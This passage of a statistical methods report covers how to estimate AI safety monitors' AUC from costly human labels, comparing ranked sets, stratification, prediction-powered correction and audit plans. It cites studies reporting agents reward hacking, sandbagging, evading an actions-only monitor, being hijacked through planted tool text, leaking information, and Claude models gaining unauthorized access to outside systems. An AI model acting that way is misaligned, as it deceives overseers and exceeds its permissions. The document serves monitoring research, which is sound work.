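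This rises from 5% at the bottom of the pool to 15% at the top, so the lowest-scoring transcripts need three times the weight of the highest-scoring ones. Without weights, the estimate in this pool would center on 0.928 instead of 0.919. The bias is small because the design is only mildly unbalanced. Sevil and Yildiz use weights of this kind to estimate a distribution, dividing by the sum of the weights so that the shares add up to 1. Giving each rank stratum equal total weight, as when estimating a mean from an unbalanced sample, also works and doesn't require knowing each transcript's position in the pool.

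The proof for Moon, Wang and Lim's 2022 interval does not apply here, even for a balanced design, because it requires separate samples of harmful and harmless transcripts, with the number at each rank fixed in advance. In the mixed pool, 200 labels with sets of five would contain, on average, the following numbers of harmful transcripts.

| Rank in the set | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
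|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

The theorem requires at least two harmful transcripts at every rank, and three of these ranks will usually have none. Their method for unbalanced designs gives the five harmful strata equal influence, so it would count the rare low-ranked harmful transcripts as heavily as the many high-ranked ones. The resulting estimate would be badly wrong, centered on about 0.66. The harmful and harmless groups also aren't independent, since an extra harmful transcript at some rank means one fewer harmless transcript there.

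A valid large-sample interval has to use a variance derived from the mixed design. Hjort and colleagues' general theorem suggests that empirical likelihood could still work with a scale factor based on that variance, but not when the sample contains no harmful outputs with low monitor scores to put weight on.

### Which labels reduce the uncertainty

To compare designs, it helps to know how much each transcript affects the estimate. Let $p$ be the share of the pool that is harmful. If a harmful transcript outscores a share $V$ of the harmless ones, and a share $W$ of the harmful transcripts outscore a given harmless one, with ties counting one half in both, their influence values are

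$$\frac{V-\mathrm{AUC}}{p}\quad\text{(harmful)},\qquad \frac{W-\mathrm{AUC}}{1-p}\quad\text{(harmless)}.$$

In a large simple random sample, the error in the AUC estimate is close to the average influence value of the labeled transcripts. The estimate's variance is therefore approximately the variance of the influence values divided by the number of labels. This agrees with DeLong's formula when the sample contains harmful transcripts in their true proportion.

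| Score band | Influence of a harmful transcript | Influence of a harmless transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −12.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| High | 1.76 | −0.57 |

The four harmful transcripts in the low band make up 0.4% of the pool but account for 86% of the variance.

Under simple random sampling, the variance per label is 0.739. Stratified sampling, with labels allocated in proportion to band size, removes the variance between band averages, which leaves 0.702. Balanced ranked set sampling with sets of five removes only the variance between rank averages, which leaves 0.735.

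The best allocation follows Neyman's rule, which gives each band labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the influence values within it. This allocation puts 92% of the labels in the low band, 1% in the middle and 7% in the high band, for a variance of 0.607. The original plan was nearly the reverse, with half its labels in the high band. In a large pool with the same proportions, its variance would be 2.55 per label, about three and a half times that of simple random sampling.

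An auditor who wants to know how common harm is should divide the labels differently. For that purpose the best allocation in the same pool is 51% low, 27% middle and 22% high.

All these figures depend on the number of missed harms in the low band, which the audit is meant to find. The table varies that number and leaves the other two bands unchanged.

| Harmful in the low band | AUC | Simple random | Ranked sets of five | Proportional strata | Best allocation | Share of labels in the low band under the best allocation |
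|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.252 | 0.243 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.919 | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.607 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.873 | 1.093 | 1.078 | 0.995 | 0.876 | 89% |

A single missed harm multiplies the variance under simple random sampling by seven and completely changes the best allocation. An auditor who assumes there are no missed harms would label nothing in the low band and would never find out that the assumption was wrong. Planning for a few missed harms when there are none does much less damage, so it is the safer choice.

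These large-sample variances are accurate only when an audit has many labels. In a large pool with the same proportions, 500 labels under the best allocation would include about 458 from the low band, where one transcript in 200 is harmful. About one such audit in ten would find no harmful transcripts there. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 598 labels in the low band alone.

### Ranked sets or strata

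Kaur and colleagues compared ranked set sampling with stratified sampling in 1996, for environmental surveys that have a second variable to guide the selection. The standards body ASTM describes ranked set sampling as stratified sampling "at the sample level", because the strata come from ranking small sets and the population doesn't have to be divided beforehand.

Ranked sets are convenient, but their rank strata overlap. In the pool of 1,000, the highest-ranked of five transcripts comes from the high band only 23% of the time. It comes from the middle band 45% of the time and from the low band 33% of the time, which happens when all five transcripts are from the low band. Score bands don't overlap, so stratifying by them separates the transcripts much better. The three bands remove nine times as much of the variance of the AUC estimate as ranked sets of five do. Larger sets would narrow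 the gap, but they could only approach the 0.702 of proportional strata.

The difference is wider for the proportion of harmful transcripts. Balanced ranked sets of five have a relative efficiency of 1.10 in this pool, compared with 1.77 for proportional strata and 3.16 for the best allocation. These figures fit the advice in an EPA table of sampling designs, which suggests simple random or stratified sampling for the prevalence of a rare trait and lists ranked sets "for means only". That restriction is too strict in theory, since a proportion is a mean, but it is sound practical advice for rare traits.

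Stratifying requires an easily obtained score for every unit in the population. McIntyre's surveyor had no such scores, but a monitor's auditors already have them and can form the bands without extra work. Ranked sets become attractive again if the ranker is a person who can skim only a few hundred transcripts, or a model too expensive to run on the whole pool. Auditors could then stratify by monitor score and use ranked sets within a band, where transcripts with similar scores may still look very different to a reader.

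## 2023 to 2026: using automatic scores to save human labels in AI evaluation

Expert review of one AI output can cost several dollars in fields such as healthcare and law, while a verdict from a second language model acting as a judge costs cents, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026). This is another case of the costly-label problem, and since 2023 researchers have developed several ways to use a judge's scores without assuming they are correct. Most of this work estimates an average, such as the share of unsafe answers, which is easier than estimating the AUC.

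### Correcting a judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of labeled outputs with a large set that only the judge has scored. Their estimate of the average label is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-Y_j).$$

Here $\tilde f_i$ are the judge's scores for the $N$ unlabeled outputs, and $f_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's scores and the human labels for $n$ randomly chosen outputs. The first term is the judge's average score on the unlabeled outputs, and the second is its average error on the labeled ones. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the second term subtracts the bias. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

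Suppose a judge flags 3% of 200,000 unlabeled transcripts as harmful. Auditors label 500 other transcripts, chosen at random, and find 12 harmful ones, or 2.4%. The judge flags 18 of the same 500, or 3.6%, including 10 of the 12. On the labeled transcripts, the judge overstates the rate by 1.2 percentage points, and subtracting this from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 1.8%. Its standard error is 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for the estimate from the labels alone.

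The gain is small because the formula gives the judge's scores full weight. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the scores by a weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. The best weight here is 0.55, which moves the estimate to 2.1% and reduces the standard error to 0.51.

With the best weight and a large unlabeled pool, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this for the difference between two translation systems, and the same algebra holds for a single average. In the example, the correlation is 0.67, so the saving is 45%.

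The correction's saving of $\rho^2$ is equivalent to a relative efficiency of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, the limit that ranked sets approach under the normal model as the sets grow. At a correlation of 0.7, the correction has a relative efficiency of 1.96, compared with 1.46 for ranked sets of five. When estimating a mean, an analyst who has numerical scores for the whole pool therefore loses precision by using only their order within small sets. GLIDE, the software library that Merad and colleagues describe, offers five sampling designs but does not include ranked sets.

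Merad and colleagues tested the correction on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labeled as safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated about 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the expert labels. In 1,000 repetitions, combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 human labels alone would give, depending on the design. The squared-correlation rule, adjusted for the small pool, predicts 140. Confidence intervals based only on the judge's verdicts were narrow but rarely contained the true rate.

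A judge with high accuracy may not reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used human labels only to estimate each judge's two error rates, then used those rates to correct the share of answers it accepted. Even under ideal assumptions, this method required fewer labels than simple random sampling for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the method would have needed four times as many labels as random sampling. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. PPI++ avoids such losses in large samples because it can give a poor judge a weight near zero.

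### Stratification leaves little to correct

A team can use automatic scores before labeling, to choose a sample, or afterwards, to correct the estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step adds. They took four datasets in which people had already labeled every item, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each procedure selected. Three of the datasets, AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, record which of two responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, with labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

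Liu and colleagues use proportional stratified sampling with ten score bands as their reference method. With labels for a quarter of each pool, sampling without score bands had a mean squared error 7–62% larger than the reference method's on the preference datasets, and nearly three times as large for one of the question-answering systems. When they shuffled the scores, the advantage of the bands disappeared.

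They then added a prediction-powered correction to the stratified samples. Even the best fixed linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%, and a real audit couldn't calculate it because it requires the complete set of labels. One version fitted to the sampled labels had effects ranging from a 2.5% reduction in the error to a 0.5% increase.

Score bands and corrections use much of the same information. In the pool of 1,000 transcripts from the previous section, the three score bands explain 43% of the variation in the labels. Proportional sampling within the bands removes that 43%, so a correction based on the same bands has nothing left to remove. The preference datasets show this overlap as the number of bands grows.

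| Score bands in each natural group | Squared error with a fitted linear calibration, relative to the same design without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616–0.945 |
| 5 | 0.979–1.000 |
| 10 | 0.992–1.005 |

Using more bands can increase the error. With 100 labels, ten bands in each of HelpSteer3's four task groups make 40 strata, 30 of which get only two labels. Five bands per group gave a smaller error there.

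### Choosing where the labels go

Neyman allocation requires the variation within each band, which Liu and colleagues estimated from the automatic scores. They treated a score near 0 or 1 as a sign that the labels in a band would nearly all agree. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

In the best case, a system's five lowest bands contained no variation, so moving labels out of them did no harm. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top band implied that the evidence supported almost every answer, but people found support for only 77%. The rule had cut that band from 25 labels to five. An audit runs the same risk if it labels few outputs that a monitor scores low.

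Labeling the same number of outputs in every band can also make an estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 200 labels, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation and 2.46 with proportional allocation. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8, so equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying. Most answers fell into a few confidence levels, but equal allocation put most of the labels in the other levels. The best possible allocation gave 2.41, only slightly better than proportional allocation.

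Using a pilot sample's labels both to find the variable bands and to estimate the share of harmful transcripts can bias the estimate. Suppose 5% of a band is harmful and auditors label ten transcripts as a pilot. If they find no harm, they label ten more; otherwise they label 90 more. The pilot then makes up half of the final sample when it contains no harmful transcripts, but a tenth when it contains some. The pooled share of harmful transcripts averages 3.8% instead of 5%, so the audit tends to understate missed harm.

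In Liu and colleagues' experiments on AttributedQA, the best rule averaged the pilot's allocation with the one based on automatic scores. It had a smaller squared error than the score-based allocation for 17 of 19 systems, but nominal 95% intervals from the pooled labels covered the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With the pilot's allocation alone, coverage was 75.24–91.22%. On the preference datasets, the averaged rule improved on the score-based one in only one of eight comparisons.

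Removing the bias didn't fix the intervals. Another estimator combined the pilot and later labels with weights fixed in advance, so both the estimate and its estimated variance were right on average. Coverage was only 85–93% with 250 labels per system. The variance estimate was usually too small, with a median of 55–75% of the correct value, and occasionally far too large. When Liu and colleagues substituted the correct variance, coverage rose to 94–95%.

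Active methods set a separate labeling probability for each item, usually higher where the automatic score seems likely to be wrong. The active method RobustASI had a smaller error than a version of itself with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat the plain stratified mean for only four, and a simpler active method did so for seven. The comparison with uniform sampling therefore greatly overstates the benefit of active selection for a team that could have used score bands. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the planned number in about 48% of runs.

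At 250 labels per system, the score-based allocation reduced the error in the estimated average for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often (97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation). The allocation also affects how much the errors in two systems' estimates cancel when an evaluator compares them. A lab that uses the same labels to choose between two monitors should therefore check the precision of the estimated difference in AUC.

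Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten score bands, without a pilot. This advice is sound for averages like theirs, but serious harm in deployment is far rarer than human preferences or supported answers, and a monitor audit can't label a quarter of its pool.

### Importance sampling for rare errors

Importance sampling can help when errors are rare. It is more likely to draw items whose scores suggest an error, and it corrects for this with inverse-probability weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) applies importance sampling separately within strata and allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size.

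They estimated the error rates of classifiers on six datasets. The table gives the efficiency relative to simple random sampling for some of their settings. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, and the private dataset has 342,035 cases.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
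| Private dataset | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private dataset | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

These gains are much larger than any that balanced ranked sets can offer for a rare trait, but they depend on the score. For the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, and adding strata corrected this. Strata can also lower efficiency, because taking a proportional number of labels from each stratum prevents the sampler from concentrating on the most error-prone ones. On another digit dataset, with 80 labels, importance sampling had a relative efficiency of 3.44 alone and 2.20 with strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried a grid of settings for each dataset, whereas an auditor has to pick one before seeing any labels.

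All these tests estimate an error rate. Concentrating labels where harm is likely can make an AUC estimate worse, as it did in the pool of 1,000.

### Active inference for averages over pairs

The AUC compares transcripts in pairs, so a method for it has to handle pairs. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend active sampling to U-statistics, the family that includes the Mann–Whitney estimate. Let $h(Y_i,Y_j)$ be the quantity to average. A model predicts each unknown value as $\hat Y_i$, and the sampler labels item $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. With $\xi_i=1$ for labeled items and 0 for the rest, the estimate for pairs is

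$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left\{h(\hat Y_i,\hat Y_j)+\frac{\xi_i\,\xi_j}{\pi_i\,\pi_j}\Big[h(Y_i,Y_j)-h(\hat Y_i,\hat Y_j)\Big]\right\}.$$

The first part uses predictions for every pair, and the second corrects them with the pairs in which both items have labels. The inverse-probability weights multiply, so a pair of items that each had a 1 in 40 chance of being labeled counts as 1,600 pairs. Wang and colleagues divide the correction by the sum of the pair weights instead of the number of pairs to limit the variance that such large weights cause.

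The best labeling probabilities depend on how much a wrong prediction would change an item's average comparison with all the others. Let $h_1(y)$ be the average of $h$ when one item has the value $y$ and the other is random, and let $\hat h_1$ be the same average for predicted values. With $X_i$ for what is known about an item before labeling, the optimal rule is

$$\pi_i\propto\sqrt{E\Big[\big(h_1(Y_i)-\hat h_1(\hat Y_i)\big)^2\,\Big|\,X_i\Big]}.$$

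Measuring income inequality shows why this differs from labeling wherever the prediction is uncertain. Wang and colleagues measure inequality by the average income gap between two random people. A small error in the predicted income of someone near the median hardly changes that average, because it widens the gap with about half of the population and narrows the gap with the other half. The same error for a very rich person changes nearly every gap in the same direction, so it shifts the average much more.

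An estimated rule may give some items almost no chance of a label, so Wang and colleagues mix 70% of the estimated rule with 30% uniform sampling. Each item then keeps at least 30% of its uniform chance, which limits its weight to 3.3 times its weight under uniform sampling. The weight for a pair of items is limited to about 11 times its uniform value.

In the main experiments, the 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. For income inequality in US census data, the method needed roughly 60% fewer labels than uniform sampling without predictions. It needed about 20% fewer for a Wilcoxon statistic, which measured whether hemoglobin shifted around the start of anesthesia, and for Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that measured how well GPT-3.5 ordered news articles by political leaning. In these last two tasks, uniform sampling with predictions achieved about half of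 that saving.

These savings exclude the labels needed to train the prediction models. For the hemoglobin task, the budgets ran from 76 to 304 labels, while training used 760. A 20% saving at the largest budget is about 76 labels, so the method reduces total labeling only if a hospital already has the training data. The income task needed 1,000 training labels, but its budgets reached 16,000.

### The AUC with unknown labels

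Wang and colleagues list the AUC among the U-statistics but don't test it. With known labels, it is an ordinary average over harmful–harmless pairs. In a monitor audit, nobody knows which pairs those are, and the AUC becomes a ratio:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{A}{B},\qquad B=2p(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the unknown share of harmful transcripts, and $B$ is the probability that exactly one of two random transcripts is harmful. $A$ is the probability that exactly one is harmful and it has the higher score, with a tie counting one half. Only about one random pair in 13 is informative about the AUC if 4% of transcripts are harmful, and about one in 100 if 0.5% are.

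Wang and colleagues' first estimator, before they rescale the weights, is unbiased for $A$ and $B$ separately but not for their ratio. In large samples, the error in the ratio is approximately the error in $A-\mathrm{AUC}\times B$, divided by $B$. That difference is again an average over pairs, so the optimal rule applies to it. If $q_i$ is the predicted probability that transcript $i$ is harmful, the rule becomes

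$$\pi_i\propto\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}\;\times\;\big|\,I_{\text{harmful}}(i)-I_{\text{harmless}}(i)\,\big|,$$

where the two $I$ terms are the influence values from the previous section that transcript $i$ would have under each label. The first factor is the uncertainty about the label, and the second is how much the label matters.

Leaving out the second factor can make the AUC estimate less precise than simple random sampling would. In the pool of 1,000, sampling by label uncertainty alone reproduces the best allocation for the harm rate, but its variance per label for the AUC is 1.01, compared with 0.739 for simple random sampling. The full rule reproduces the Neyman allocation for the AUC. Proportional allocation requires no guess about missed harm and needs only 16% more labels than the Neyman allocation.

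The monitor's own scores can't improve much on this. They explain 43% of the variation in the labels but only 5% of the variation in the influence values, because they can't show which low-scoring transcripts are harmful.

A second judge with different information could reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose one reads all 800 transcripts in the low band and flags three of the four harmful ones, along with eight of the 796 harmless ones. Treating the flagged and unflagged transcripts as separate strata lowers the variance under the best sampling plan from 0.607 to 0.233, which saves 62% of the labels in a large pool with these proportions. A judge that missed the same four harmful transcripts as the monitor would save almost nothing. Even with the better judge, the best plan puts 74% of the labels on low-scoring transcripts that the judge didn't flag, because the fourth harmful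 transcript is among them.

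## 2025 to 2026: how safety monitors are evaluated, and which sampling design fits

An AUC describes one version of a monitor reading transcripts from particular AI models, and both monitors and models change quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make agents easy to monitor during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one experiment, recent models evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. AISI also considers the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood.

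### Four published evaluations

| Evaluation | Harmful | Harmless | Source of labels | AUC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reward hacking | 103 | 1,014 | human review | 0.96 | 95%, bootstrap |
| METR, sandbagging | about 1,500 | 1,014 | prompts and human review | 0.91 | 95%, bootstrap |
| McKenzie and colleagues | about 3,230 | about 3,230 | GPT-4o, partly checked by hand | above 0.91 on average | covers retraining only |
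| Gao, AgentDojo setting | 38 cases | 75 cases | automatic check | 0.92 | for differences between monitors |
| *Exposure Is Not Commitment* | 141 | 139 | the agent's own action | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.60, bootstrap |

METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, built a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts called MALT. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them. They followed up odd scores, keyword searches and automated flags, and found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the rules of its task. They found almost no natural sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, so METR instructed a model to do it. Language models then rated the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10. Most of these models rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so many pairs of transcripts tie and need half credit in the AUC.

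The reward hacking transcripts already existed, so the main effort was having people read and label them. But METR reviewed the runs its searches found, and each run's chance of selection is unknown, so inverse-probability weighting is impossible and the AUC describes only the kind of cheating those searches find. A logit or two-sample empirical likelihood interval would work for that narrower AUC if it accounted for repeated tasks. One monitor's AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89, a range METR calls relatively large. Hanley and McNeil's planning formula gives the same range for an AUC of 0.84 with 103 harmful and 1,014 harmless transcripts.

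In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on detecting conversations that could lead to serious consequences, which isn't quite the same as detecting harm. Labels were costly here too, so they had GPT-4o label six test sets totaling 6,461 conversations. Their error bars come from training each probe three times. They gave none for monitors that consist of a prompted language model, reasoning that such a monitor always returns the same score for a given conversation, but its AUC would still vary with the sample of conversations. For the smallest test set, with 86 conversations, the planning formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.065 at an AUC of 0.91. Any of the standard intervals would have accounted for this sampling uncertainty, and a random hand-labeled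 subset would also have allowed a prediction-powered correction of GPT-4o's labels.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors in four settings. One was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's tools tries to hijack it. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted goal, so both labels and scores are easy to get, and ranked set sampling would save nothing. Distinct cases are scarce. Gao ran each case ten times, and 38 cases had at least one unsafe attempt, 75 had at least one safe attempt, and 31 had both. The right confidence interval comes from resampling whole cases, which Gao did for the differences between monitors.

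*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) also takes the labels for its 280 cases from what the agent did. Its results show that an interval can be precise but uninformative. A monitor that reads the same tool call that determines the label has an AUC of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000. As the paper notes, this result is true by definition, so it is not evidence that the monitor could predict anything. Another monitor has an AUC of 0.500 with an interval from 0.500 to 0.500, which is what resampling produces when every case gets the same score.

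None of these evaluations had an expensive score, as a test of a human expert or of a lengthy investigation by AI agents would.

### A plan for costly scores

MALT's sandbagging runs are already labeled, so they would suit a test of a human expert. Suppose a lab has time for the expert to rate 45 sandbagging runs and 45 benign ones, at forty minutes each. It draws 135 runs at random from each group and divides them into sets of three. The lab randomly assigns which rank the expert will rate in each set, using each rank for 15 sets per group. A junior reader who doesn't know the assigned ranks then orders the runs in each set by how suspicious the expert is likely to find them. At five minutes per set, the ranking takes 7.5 hours, compared with 60 hours for the expert's ratings.

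If a small model can score every run for a few dollars, the lab should use those scores to divide each group into bands and sample from the bands instead.

The lab should record the group, set, judged rank, any ties, the ranker's identity and the task for every rated run. The expert should see the runs in random order, without their labels or ranks. If earlier tests suggest an AUC above 0.9, the lab can shift a few ratings to the lowest-ranked sandbagging runs and the highest-ranked benign ones, but it should keep at least five or so ratings at every rank.

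The AUC estimate is the share of pairs, one output from each group, that the monitor's ratings order correctly. Ties count as half, and each rank stratum gets equal weight. The confidence interval is Moon, Wang and Lim's, with ties also counted as half in its variances. If the strata have unequal counts, each stratum's variance is divided by its own count. This interval fails when the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, and the lab then needs the binomial limit based on a threshold it fixed in advance.

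### A plan for costly labels

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how human reviewers at companies that monitor their own agents read the transcripts the monitor flags. The highest-scoring transcripts therefore already have labels, and an audit should use most of its own labeling budget on the rest.

Suppose a monitor scores 200,000 transcripts in a month. It flags 400, and reviewers read them all and find 60 harmful. Auditors can label 600 more. They first need a complete list of the month's transcripts from the system's logs, because no sampling design can correct for transcripts missing from the list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed relevant transcripts. After Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic used an AI-run search to collect about 141,000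 transcripts that might have involved internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a lightweight first pass that left 9.2 million for Claude to review.

The auditors sort the 199,600 unflagged transcripts by score and divide them into five to ten bands. They draw the 600 at random, taking from each band in proportion to its size. If they can run a second judge that uses different information from the monitor, they can also split the lowest bands by its verdict. Ranked sets are suitable only within a band, with a person doing the ranking.

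For each sampled transcript, the auditors record its chance of selection, its band, its score, the versions of the monitor and the agent, and the task and user it came from. If they can't judge a transcript, they keep it in the sample and note why.

The estimator is the inverse-probability-weighted AUC, in which flagged transcripts have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of about 333. For the confidence interval, the auditors can compute the variance of the weighted influence values within each band and construct the interval on the logit scale. Moon and colleagues' interval doesn't apply to this design.

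If few of the 600 are harmful, the auditors should report an upper limit on missed harm alongside the AUC or instead of it. If none are harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit is nearly 1,000 harmful transcripts among those the monitor didn't flag. At that limit, the monitor would have caught only about 6% of all harm.

### Errors and disagreements in the labels

Both plans treat the label as the truth. Suppose that a share $a$ of the transcripts labeled harmful are really harmless, and a share $b$ of those labeled harmless are really harmful. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the monitor score, then sorting the pairs by their true classes gives

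$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{observed}}-\tfrac12=(1-a-b)\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

Labeling harmful runs as benign pulls the AUC toward 0.5. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without review, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If all the mislabeled runs were reward hacking, using the unreviewed runs as the benign group would lower an AUC of 0.96 to 0.93. Adding the unreviewed runs to the 1,014 reviewed runs would shorten the confidence interval by less than 1%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful runs, 103. METR was therefore right to report results only on reviewed runs.

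Reviewers' false positives distort a monitor's measured AUC far more when harm is rare. Suppose one transcript in 200 is harmful, and reviewers catch every one but also label one in 200 harmless transcripts as harmful. Their labels are 99.5% correct, yet half of the transcripts they call harmful aren't, and a monitor with a true AUC of 0.95 appears to have an AUC of 0.73. The obvious remedy is a second, independent review of every transcript labeled harmful, which would mean rereading only about six transcripts in a random sample of 600.

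Missed harm can instead inflate the measured AUC, because reviewers may miss the same harm the monitor misses. If one harmful transcript in ten is so well disguised that it scores like a harmless one, and the monitor scores the other nine above everything harmless, the true AUC is 0.95. If the reviewers also miss the disguised transcripts, the audit's AUC will be almost exactly 1. Rereading the transcripts labeled harmful can't reveal this, so some of the second reviews should go to randomly chosen transcripts labeled harmless, with more time or better tools.

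Agreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of their error rate. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same final verdict on 90.5% of cases. Two judges that were each wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors, would agree that often. Language models probably share some mistakes, though, in which case the true error rate would be higher.

McKenzie and colleagues dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated in the middle of its scale or wasn't confident about. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than deployment, where a monitor has to score unclear conversations too. Their probes did worse on datasets where human labelers agreed less. An audit can keep disputed transcripts and report the AUC twice, first counting them as harmful and then as harmless.

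### Many transcripts from one task

MALT's transcripts cover only 403 tasks, in 86 families of similar tasks. An agent that finds a loophole in one task will often use it again, and a monitor that misses it once is likely to keep missing it. Treating such runs as independent makes the confidence interval for the monitor's AUC too narrow.

Suppose 100 harmful runs come from 20 tasks, five from each, and the placement values of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The harmful part of the variance is then $1+4\times0.5=3$ times what the standard formula assumes, so the 100 runs are worth about 33 independent ones. With many tasks, the influence values from the previous sections give a corrected standard error. Add up the values of all the labeled transcripts from task $g$ and call the total $T_g$. For a simple random sample of tasks, with $N$ labeled transcripts in all,

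$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_g T_g^2}.$$

Resampling whole tasks instead of single transcripts achieves the same thing. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) resamples whole episodes to evaluate probes meant to detect the call in which an agent leaks information. One probe had an AUC of 0.82 on test episodes, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

The same paper compares leaking calls only with other calls from the same scenario and round. Leaks tended to happen in early rounds, so a probe could otherwise get a good overall AUC just by rating early rounds as risky. An auditor should decide which AUC to estimate. The pooled AUC measures how well the monitor ranks everything in the queue, which includes ranking risky tasks above safer ones. The within-task AUC measures how well it separates good behavior from bad on the same task.

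The simplest way to form ranked sets is to draw tasks first and then take one transcript from each, because runs of the same task are too similar for ranking to help much. This gives every task equal weight, so the estimated AUC can differ from the AUC for the whole pool if some tasks have far more transcripts than others.

Clusters also affect false alarms. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts at each task, 40% of harmless tasks will raise at least one alarm.

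### A monitor or model that changes

Developers often revise a monitor while collecting labels. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes running a monitor on 100 random runs, checking the cases it flagged as severe, and then rewriting its instructions. AISI revised a cheating monitor several times, tested it on cheating that people had identified, and treated its final counts as lower bounds. These are sensible ways to build a monitor, but labels that guided the revisions will make the finished monitor look better than it is, so the auditors need a separate random sample that the developers haven't seen.

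In the costly-label problem, auditors can evaluate a new version of the monitor by running it on the transcripts they have already labeled and calculating a new AUC. The weights stay the same because they depend on how the auditors originally chose the transcripts. In the costly-score problem, the labels can still be reused, but replacing the expert or the monitor halfway means starting the scoring again.

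A new version of the agent needs fresh labels because its transcripts come from a different population. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, so an AUC measured on last month's agent may overstate the monitor's AUC on its successor. The auditors should treat each version as its own stratum and report a separate AUC for each.

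A shift can also make the alarm threshold inaccurate without changing the AUC. If all the scores rise by ten points, their order stays the same but many more harmless transcripts cross the threshold. In AgentDojo, Gao used 100 cases set aside to choose a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases. On the test cases, it flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the two sets of cases had come from the same population, the chance of flagging at least 14 would have been about 0.2%. An audit lasting several months could repeat this comparison each month with its randomly sampled harmless transcripts.

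### Equal AUC, different detection

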